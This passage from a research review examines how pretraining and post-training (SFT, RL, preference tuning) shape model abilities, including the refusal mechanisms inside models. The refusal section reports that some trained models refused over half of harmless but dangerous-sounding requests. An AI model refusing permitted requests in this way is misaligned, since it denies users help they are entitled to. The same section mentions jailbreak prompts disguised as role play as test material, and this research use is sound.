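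In a separate test, Latif and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, for the Instruct model after SFT. At a temperature of 1.6, the model's output had broken down, so SORRY-Bench's judge found that it fulfilled 0% of the harmful requests. The instruction-following model's low unsafe rate is therefore not enough to show that it refuses.

RL without safety prompts can also make an existing assistant safer. The longer RL run on the 32-billion-weight Think model raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, although the RL data had no separate safety category. That model had already been trained on safety examples in SFT and DPO, so RL may have made it apply that training more consistently. The RL-Zero models had not been trained on such examples, apart from whatever refusals were in the base model's training data.

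### Whether more training adds skill or only style

If post-training only taught a style, scores should stop rising after a small number of examples. Raghavendra and colleagues, who separated formatting errors from reasoning errors in their comparison with LIMA, tested this with models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Scores on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts followed a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. Each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor, so scores kept rising well beyond the first hundred examples. They also found that suitable post-training made models better at using facts that were new to them.

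A rising score doesn't prove that the skill is new, though. Pretraining could have left a model able to solve a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a large amount of fine-tuning might be necessary to make it succeed every time. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

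Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 7.5%, and its average pass@16 is about 69%. If RL raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@16 falls to 50%, because the model now solves A much more reliably but can no longer solve B.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) contrasts two findings from 2025. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models outperform their base models when given few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when given many. They concluded that RL mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Yuan and colleagues trained models on separate functions $f$ and $g$ but not on the combination $f(g(x))$. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings.

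Qu argues that both can be right, because the effect of RL depends on what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces a complete solution, RL can make that solution more common. If it has mastered every step but never combines them, RL has no success to reward. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs further supervised training first. Experiments on synthetic tasks with three small language models supported this distinction. Some models reliably carried out every step but did not improve under RL, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, RL produced large gains.

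The same problem can arise with refusal. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, and training generates a group of eight responses per prompt. Only about 1 group in 1,250 will contain a refusal, and the others would teach the model nothing about refusing. If the model instead refuses once in ten attempts, more than half the groups will contain a refusal. Supervised examples can avoid this problem because they raise the probability of a refusal even if the model has never written one.

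### A controlled test in chess

The training data of large language models is so varied that researchers can seldom tell whether a model already had a solution before RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore reproduced the training process on a smaller scale with chess. They pretrained networks with 5 million to 1 billion weights on sequences of moves from human games. They then used SFT to teach the networks to reason in chess moves rather than words, writing out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL to train the networks on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

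The effect of RL depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mainly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred after SFT. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of correct moves that had been almost absent, along with some wrong moves. Pass@1 therefore improved throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. In the smallest of the four models compared, which had 20 million weights, pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL.

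These results don't show whether the moves were new, because they were only "almost absent" before. Good moves in chess are also easier to find by chance than good written answers. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so even a weak player will sometimes try the best one, but an answer of several sentences has far too many alternatives for chance to help much.

Pretraining still influenced how much RL could achieve. Shen and colleagues found that the loss after pretraining predicted performance after RL, and that networks with more pretraining improved faster during RL. A language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. But further pretraining brought diminishing returns, so it could not simply replace RL. For the chess model with 20 million weights, the best share of computation to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total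 budget grew.

Preference tuning may also extend what a model can do. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the Think model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DPO improved pass@k for values of $k$ up to 32. They interpret this as the model becoming able to solve more problems, though the test doesn't rule out that the earlier model would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

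### SFT and RL on the same data

SFT and RL usually use different data, which makes them hard to compare. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed this difference by training two copies of the same base model on identical data, one with SFT and one with RL. They did this for two Qwen models and tested them on mathematics and on general questions. Three of the eight tests illustrate the results, given as scores out of 100:

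| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but SFT often lowered performance elsewhere. Qwen3-4B's large gain on CommonsenseQA after RL calls for some caution, because the base model's score of 20.1 is about what guessing would give on five-option questions. The base model may have been able to answer many of them but failed to present its answers in the expected form. Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 77.6, gained nothing from RL on this test.

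To see what changed inside the models, Shi and colleagues used sparse crosscoders. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of two or more models with one shared list of features. For each feature it learns a separate vector $w$ for each model, and the size of the vectors shows where the feature matters:

$$\frac{\lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert w_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

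A value of 0.5 means the base and tuned models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the tuned model. Most features were close to 0.5 after both SFT and RL. SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while RL changed the base model's features more gradually and kept most of that model's internal structure.

A feature count alone would be weak evidence, since sparse autoencoders can find neat features even in random networks. Shi and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the answers. They selected problems that the RL model solved and the base model didn't, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model on every task. Disabling these features made the RL model worse, and amplifying them made the base model better, even on tasks that weren't used to choose them. So RL worked at least partly by making stronger use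 of features the base model already had. SFT introduced more new features, but they came with a loss of general ability.

### How the training method changes refusal inside a model

Even if a base model can already recognise harmful requests, post-training may determine how it turns that recognition into a refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with three methods and then compared how each version computes a refusal:

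- **Plain SFT** on example responses.
- **SFT with reasoning**, in which each response first explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- **ORPO**, a form of preference tuning that combines SFT on the preferred response with a penalty on the rejected one.

Both kinds of SFT used the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Part of its effect may therefore come from the difference in data.

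The table shows two percentages for each version. The first is the share of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection, many of them disguised as role play or written in code, that drew an unsafe response. The second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
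| Plain SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

After plain SFT, Llama still gave unsafe responses to a third of the harmful requests and refused well over half of the harmless ones. Adding reasoning to the examples improved both figures in all three models. The training method therefore affects whether a model learns to distinguish requests or just to refuse more often. The figures for harmless requests are approximate because they come from phrase matching.

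To look inside the models, Nguyen and colleagues computed each version's refusal direction from 256 pairs of prompts. At layer $l$, it is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$r^{(l)} = \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each method turned this direction away from the base model's direction and from those of the other methods. If post-training only strengthened a signal from the base model, the direction should grow longer without turning. In all three models, the directions after plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain SFT and ORPO, but grew steadily stronger from layer to layer after SFT with reasoning.

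A refusal direction shows where the model's activations differ but doesn't identify which parts of the model produce a refusal, so the team used activation patching to find them. They copied part of the network's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on its harmful or harmless counterpart, and measured how far this shifted the model towards refusing. In Llama after plain SFT, a single attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) had the dominant effect, and it worked against refusal (−0.33). After SFT with reasoning, an MLP in a late layer had the dominant effect, and it strongly promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs.

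The pattern differed between models. In Gemma, many components contributed about equally after plain SFT and ORPO, whereas MLPs dominated in Qwen after all three methods. The base model therefore influences how refusal works after post-training. The measurements also contain some noise. When the team ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice with matching settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

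The differences affect how easily developers can correct a model afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations while the model was running (steering). In Gemma after SFT with reasoning, steering the layers where the direction was strongest cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts by 18.8 percentage points. Steering the layers that had the largest effects in the patching experiment cut it by only 5.8 points. In Llama after plain SFT, steering reduced the model's score on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Refusal and ordinary knowledge apparently depend on overlapping parts of that network.

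Some of the patching results suggest that pretraining contributes to refusal. In nearly every version, copying first-layer activity from a harmful prompt into a harmless one already shifted the model towards refusal. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts of harm form during pretraining. They cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that post-training changes the refusal direction but largely preserves a model's representation of knowledge. The first-layer result is weak support, because activity there still closely reflects the words of the prompt, and copying it may do little more than insert harmful words into the harmless prompt.

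## When abilities appear during pretraining

How well post-training works depends partly on what the base model can already do, so it matters when each ability appears. Researchers can test each checkpoint as it is, or give every checkpoint the same further training first. The second method can reveal abilities that a model has partly learned but doesn't yet display.

Many of the observations of when abilities appear come from Pythia. Each of its training steps covers 2,097,152 tokens, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). So 1,000 steps are about 2.1 billion tokens, and the full 143,000 steps are about 300 billion.

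### Word frequencies and short patterns

A language model first learns which words are common. This is the easiest way to improve because it lowers the loss on almost any text and doesn't require using the preceding words. The model next learns short patterns, such as "York" after "New". Researchers measure both with n-gram counts, which estimate a word's probability from the n − 1 words before it. A 1-gram probability is the word's frequency, while a 5-gram probability uses the previous four words.

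Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the log-probabilities that each of 1,418 checkpoints gave to some 78,000 words. They based their predictions on each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Over three phases of training, the influence of word frequency first rose sharply, then fell while that of 5-gram probability rose, and finally both began to level off.

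This happens very early. In Pythia models with at least 70 million weights, the three quantities explained at least half of the variation by step 64, after 134 million tokens. When the influence of word frequency peaked, they explained 86% to 98%, depending on the model. The figure later fell, but never below 50%, even in the largest models. Any good predictor will often agree with the counts, so this doesn't mean that a fully trained model mostly counts words.

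Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model that aren't transformers, went through the same phases. Michaelov and colleagues also trained small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same texts in the same order. From step 80 on, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher. The early order of learning therefore seems to depend mainly on the text and the prediction task, and much less on the architecture or random starting weights.

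### Syntax and copying from the context

Models also learn syntax early. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models that fill in missing words learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of pretraining. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that Pythia-1.4B learned early in training to prefer the usual order of adjectives, as in "big red car".

Counts from the training text don't help a model predict a name that a story has just introduced. To predict the name when it recurs, the model has to copy it from the context. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, the pair of attention steps that also solves the needle task. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head finds the token that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises the probability of "Dursley". This works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that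 never occurred in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how these heads form in 34 transformers.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. At first, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats, and it then stayed at that level. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token's probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

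Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss also briefly fell faster, which appears as a bump in an otherwise smooth curve. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley" when the name was repeated, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

With Pythia's step size, this window would fall between steps 1,200 and 2,400, around 1% of the way through pretraining. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found similar timing with a different test, which measured Pythia-12B's loss on sequences of tokens drawn at random according to their frequency. The model made some use of the context by step 1,000 and more after step 8,000.

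Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement rather than just appearing at the same time. One-layer models, which can't combine two attention steps, developed neither induction heads nor much ability to use context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could match the previous token, one-layer models also showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the models' benefit from context. The team didn't run this experiment on their largest models, for which the evidence is mostly correlational.

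Researchers can control training more closely in simpler networks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes training a minimal model with 19 numbers, three of which together form an induction head. These three grew as the loss fell. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly sooner. In the two-layer networks of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction heads formed as the loss suddenly dropped, and accuracy then reached 99.99%.

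A similar mechanism lets models learn from examples in a prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave base models up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. When the models labeled a new sentence, dozens of attention heads found the earlier sentences of the same class and copied their labels. These heads work like induction heads, but match meanings instead of identical tokens. The same heads did this after instruction tuning, so post-training apparently kept the base model's mechanism. But the task included no written instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about instruction following.

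### Facts and tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured when OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned each of 91 small tasks. Every prompt contained examples of the task. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

The models learned to copy first, then to make simple changes to words (such as capitalising them), find facts in a passage and work out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Combined tasks, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters, usually appeared no earlier than their parts,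 but in 22 of 76 cases the combined task appeared before at least one of its parts.

Every prompt relied on examples, so the tests could not detect an ability until the model had learned to use examples. A fact may therefore have been in the weights well before the tests detected it. The tests cover language, facts, logic and arithmetic, so they also don't show when a model first refuses a request.

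### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden changes in Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model had to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The timing of the jump varied between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs did at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

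To find the cause, the team copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the difference, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump that looks sudden could have taken up to 2.1 billion tokens.

Some apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued this in 2023, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues recount in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. This scoring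 makes steady improvement look like a late, sudden jump.

Snell and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, models still began to improve suddenly when scored by a continuous measure based on probabilities. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found were in the probability of a single token, which is also a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced them.

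Averaging over many skills can hide real jumps in individual ones. If a model learns a thousand small skills abruptly but at different times, its average score rises smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained a one-layer network to compute 16 outputs, each from three of its 16 inputs. Each drop in the total loss came from learning one output.

The order in which models learned tasks varied much more between models when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. Under that definition, a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy on a task can count as having learned it at 5%.

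Internal changes may also precede a visible ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracked the number of directions in which Pythia-2.8B's activations vary on a given task. For one hard task, this number collapsed and partly recovered about 49,000 steps (103 billion tokens) before the model could do the task. For seven standard benchmarks, the number also reached its minimum within the first 256 steps, so the collapse may be a general feature of early training rather than preparation for a particular ability.

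Scores for instruction following can mislead in the same way. A response to a request with several constraints may fail because it misses just one, so a model that improves steadily on each constraint could seem to acquire the whole skill late in training.

### Giving every checkpoint the same training

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pretraining, which covered about 3 trillion tokens. They trained a separate copy of each checkpoint on each of four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and another copy on Tülu, a general collection of instructions. One of the four tasks was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested all the models, including the original checkpoints, with four examples in the prompt.

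The base model improved during pretraining on some tests and never improved on others. The table shows how many points fine-tuning added on average in each group of tests, for six of the eight checkpoints.

| Pretraining step | Approximate tokens | Tests the base model learned | Tests it never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 billion | +4.8 | +6.2 |
| 18,000 | 75 billion | +4.8 | +14.9 |
| 342,000 | 1.4 trillion | +0.4 | +28.6 |
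| 505,000 | 2.1 trillion | +3.0 | +30.4 |
| 738,000 | 3.1 trillion | +2.1 | +26.4 |
| Final version | 3.1 trillion | −0.5 | +29.0 |

On MNLI, the final base model scored 32.7%, about chance for a task with three possible answers, and earlier checkpoints did no better. After identical fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher than early ones, and the final model reached 79.2%. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for the task that didn't show in its answers before fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze write at one point that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning, but their own averages show gains rising until step 505,000.

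The contrast between the two groups is less reliable because their training differed. Sun and Dredze tested MNLI after training on MNLI itself, but they tested Hellaswag, which the base model had learned, after training on general instructions. Training on the test task would probably help more.

Sun and Dredze also varied the wording of the tasks. Early checkpoints did well after fine-tuning only if the test used the same format as the training examples. Later checkpoints did about as well when the test gave the task as an instruction in ordinary English. They conclude that fine-tuning teaches the format of a task, while further pretraining improves the ability to follow instructions. This supports the pretraining view, although the checkpoints all came from one small model and the researchers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

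Snell and colleagues used the same method to predict abilities before they appear. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights and described the score on a test as

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

$L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss and $B$ is roughly the score from guessing. The score starts to rise when the loss falls below $E$, and $A$ sets how fast it rises. If $B$ is 25%, $E$ is 2.0 and $A$ is 100 points per nat, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.1 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 35%.

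Fine-tuning on the task raised $E$, so weaker checkpoints could already do it, and more examples raised it further. With $D$ examples, the relationship was approximately

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. Using only the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, nearly all of which scored close to chance without fine-tuning, the team extrapolated this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. On all four tests, the prediction of where untuned models would start to succeed was within 0.1 nats of the true value. The method worked up to about four times the training computation ahead on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on the other two tests.

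Fine-tuned checkpoints also scored near the floor if their pretraining loss was too high. Fine-tuning could make an ability appear earlier, but it couldn't replace pretraining with the amounts of data tested. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way or reveals an ability that is already there. The third and fourth views differ on this point, and a higher score after fine-tuning is consistent with both.

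### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

RL can improve a model early in pretraining, even though it needs occasional successes to reward. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model that they pretrained on 50 billion tokens. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems with eight examples in the prompt before RL, and about 18% without any examples after RL. For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone gave about the same first-attempt accuracy as SFT followed by RL.

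RL applied directly to a checkpoint also raised pass@32, but when RL followed SFT, pass@32 fell slightly during RL. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL mainly refined them. If so, RL may seem to add abilities or only to make existing ones more reliable, depending on the training that came before it.

The figure of 4 billion tokens comes from a model whose pretraining data was about a fifth mathematics and included FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The same number of tokens from ordinary web pages would probably have prepared the model less well. The reported results also leave out runs in which RL failed, which happened with certain seeds for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens.

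On the harder problems of the MATH test, RL alone was less effective than SFT. Bansal and colleagues tried to increase the gain from RL by changing the model's size and its pretraining data, and found that the data mattered more. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining increased its gain substantially.

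### Agent skills before post-training

An agent is a model that works on a task in steps, for example by running commands, reading the results and editing files. Agent software usually needs a model that can hold a conversation, so developers mostly test agent skills after post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests base models directly by presenting the task as a log of thoughts, commands and results, which the base model continues. The log opens with three steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt, chosen so that they don't reveal the solution. If the base model repeats an action or submits without editing anything, it gets one hint.

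The team tracked their own 30-billion-weight model through five stages of pretraining, the later of which resemble midtraining. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and gave it eight attempts at each problem.

| Stage | What changed | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better data, with questions and instructions | 10.15% |
| 3 | Records of agents at work; context extended from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
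| 4 | More agent records; context of 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | More agent records; context of 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

Stage 2 mainly taught the model to use the tools correctly. The share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, but only 36.33% of attempts produced a change that could be applied to the software. That share rose to 63.88% after stage 3. The model also edited source files on its own clearly more often, in 42.86% of attempts, and the share in which it actively tested its work rose clearly to 65.64%.

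It is unclear whether the gain of about 17 points in stage 3 came from the agent records, the longer context, or the two together. The agent records may have taught the model to edit and test. The longer context may have let it keep track of an attempt that runs to many thousands of tokens, which is longer than the stage 2 model was trained on. Or both changes may have been necessary, because a short context would cut off long records.

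Two more training runs from the end of stage 2 could separate the effects of agent records and longer texts. One would add agent records but keep the old context length, and the other would add longer texts but no agent records. If the first gained 12 points and the second 2, the remaining 3 would come from the combination. The small gains in stages 4 and 5 suggest that extending the context beyond 32,000 tokens added little, but the step from 8,000 to 32,000 could still have been important.

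Whichever explanation is right, the model learned to edit and test before post-training, but it learned from data that developers also use in post-training. So an ability in a base model may not have come from ordinary web text.

Post-trained models were still considerably more reliable. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 34% of the problems as a base model and 49% after post-training, while MiMo-V2.5 went from 38% to 74%. The comparison is approximate because the post-trained versions used ordinary agent software. Both base models often edited files and ran tests, but they recovered poorly from mistakes and often failed to finish. After a failed test, the base models made a valid new edit about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions. The MiMo base model explicitly submitted its work in 27% of attempts, and the post-trained version did so in 89%.

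## How much must be added before a model can do a task

When people say that a model has an ability, they may mean any of three things. The ability is *displayed* if the model does the task when asked. It is *elicitable* if a small addition, such as a prompt or a few examples, makes the model do the task. It is *learnable* if the model can do the task after extensive training.

The four views often mean different things by saying a model "can do" a task. The claims that an untrained network has no behaviour and that post-training adds it are mainly about displayed abilities, while the claim that pretraining teaches the abilities is about elicitable ones. The experiments with random layers showed that some simple abilities are learnable even when most of the weights stay random. Two claims that sound opposed can therefore both be true of the same model. For example, the Llama-2-7B base model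 hardly displayed instruction following, but response tuning could elicit it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that testing a model with nothing added doesn't show whether it lacks an ability or has one that could be elicited, because the starting score can be the same in both cases. For example, Sun and Dredze's OLMo-1B checkpoints differed on MNLI only after fine-tuning. Since there is no natural boundary between a "small" addition and an "extensive" one, researchers have started to measure the size of the addition in bits.

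### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule that scores the outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems and a correct answer scores 1. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score on average:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

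A program that solves 90% of school problems without any model would probably be very long, because it would have to contain rules for understanding English as well as for arithmetic. The conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can also use a model with weights $\theta$. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

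$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

If the shortest program took 10 billion bits without the model and 1 million bits with it, the model would contain 9.999 billion bits of information about the task.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many complex tasks become simple once a program can use a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose how short the program or how high the score must be, so they plot the best score for each program length. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Under this definition, that finding doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a higher score can require a longer program.

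The definitions also limit how much an untrained model can contain. A program without the model can always write out the weights first and then run the shorter program that uses them. So

$$C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta) + \text{a constant}$$

where $K(\theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that writes out the model. It follows that no model can contain much more than $K(\theta)$ bits about any task. For a trained model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, the limit is about 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. An untrained model's weights come from a random seed, so a short script can regenerate all of them. They can contain at most a few thousand bits about mathematics, refusal or anything else. The tokeniser may contribute more, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count it as part of the model and its vocabulary reflects human text.

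This limit is compatible with the experiments in which random layers did useful calculations. Much of those layers' usefulness came from the architecture, whose code is in a software library. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat such libraries as part of the computer, so their code doesn't add to a program's length.

### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

Nobody can compute the exact task complexity, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. But any program that reaches a score gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways, each with a short Python script and some stored information:

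- A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every request.
- A data program stores compressed training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the requests.
- An adapter program stores a small set of extra weights and adds them to the model.

The prompts and examples take little space because the program uses the language model to decompress them. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the earlier example, a model gave the three tokens of "The cat sat" probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.25, so they take 3.3, 5.6 and 2.0 bits, or about 11 bits in total. The same 11 characters take 88 bits as plain text. Data programs save more space because the model predicts later examples better after training on earlier ones.

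Most of the adapter programs store each extra weight in 16 bits. The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a large matrix by adding the product of two narrow ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest LoRA adapter has 8,192 numbers and takes 131,072 bits. Storing a new value for every entry in the matrix would take about 268 million bits.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with nothing added. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, its compressed text took 654 bits, or 82 bytes, which is enough for a few worked problems at about 1 bit per token. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43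 BLEU.

Program length doesn't measure the work of finding the program or the computation needed to run it. An adapter may take only a few million bits to store, even if training it required hundreds of thousands of examples. So a short program shows that little information is missing from the model, but finding that information may still be difficult.

### Untrained, pretrained and post-trained models

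Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to an untrained, a pretrained and a post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with the untrained model and 67.6% with the pretrained one. On IFEval, their best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%, respectively. The methods included fine-tuning all the weights with up to 395,000 mathematics examples or 37,000 responses to instructions, so even a lot of training on the task itself couldn't replace pretraining.

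The untrained model would reach the pretrained model's scores if a program replaced every random weight with the corresponding pretrained one, which would take about 112 billion bits. The architecture can therefore learn the ability, but the task data in these experiments wasn't enough to teach it.

Post-training made the program needed much smaller. The pretrained model reached its best score with about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the score, and the script alone can take up a third of that length. Pretraining made strong performance possible with an addition of a few megabytes at most, and post-training put most of what was missing into the weights. Each of the two views that emphasise training after random initialisation describes part of this result.

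The reduction may be smaller than it looks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues stress that their program lengths are only upper bounds, so the pretrained model may need far less than 5 or 25 million bits. The bound is especially loose for SmolLM3, the other model in the comparison. Its pretrained version reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. But a program could instead store the training data, which compresses to only about 30 million bits, and repeat the fine-tuning.

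The post-training data of both models included problems derived from GSM8K's training set or instructions modelled on IFEval's rules, which could explain part of the reduction. The same reduction may not occur on tasks that post-training didn't cover. Most of the experiments used the pretrained model from before midtraining. If this comparison did too, some of the reduction is due to the instructions and worked solutions in the midtraining data.

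Post-training also raised the best scores the team could reach. SmolLM3's best scores rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. So post-training did more than make the pretrained model's best performance easier to reach, at least with the methods tested.

### How an untrained model can score 26.6% on IFEval

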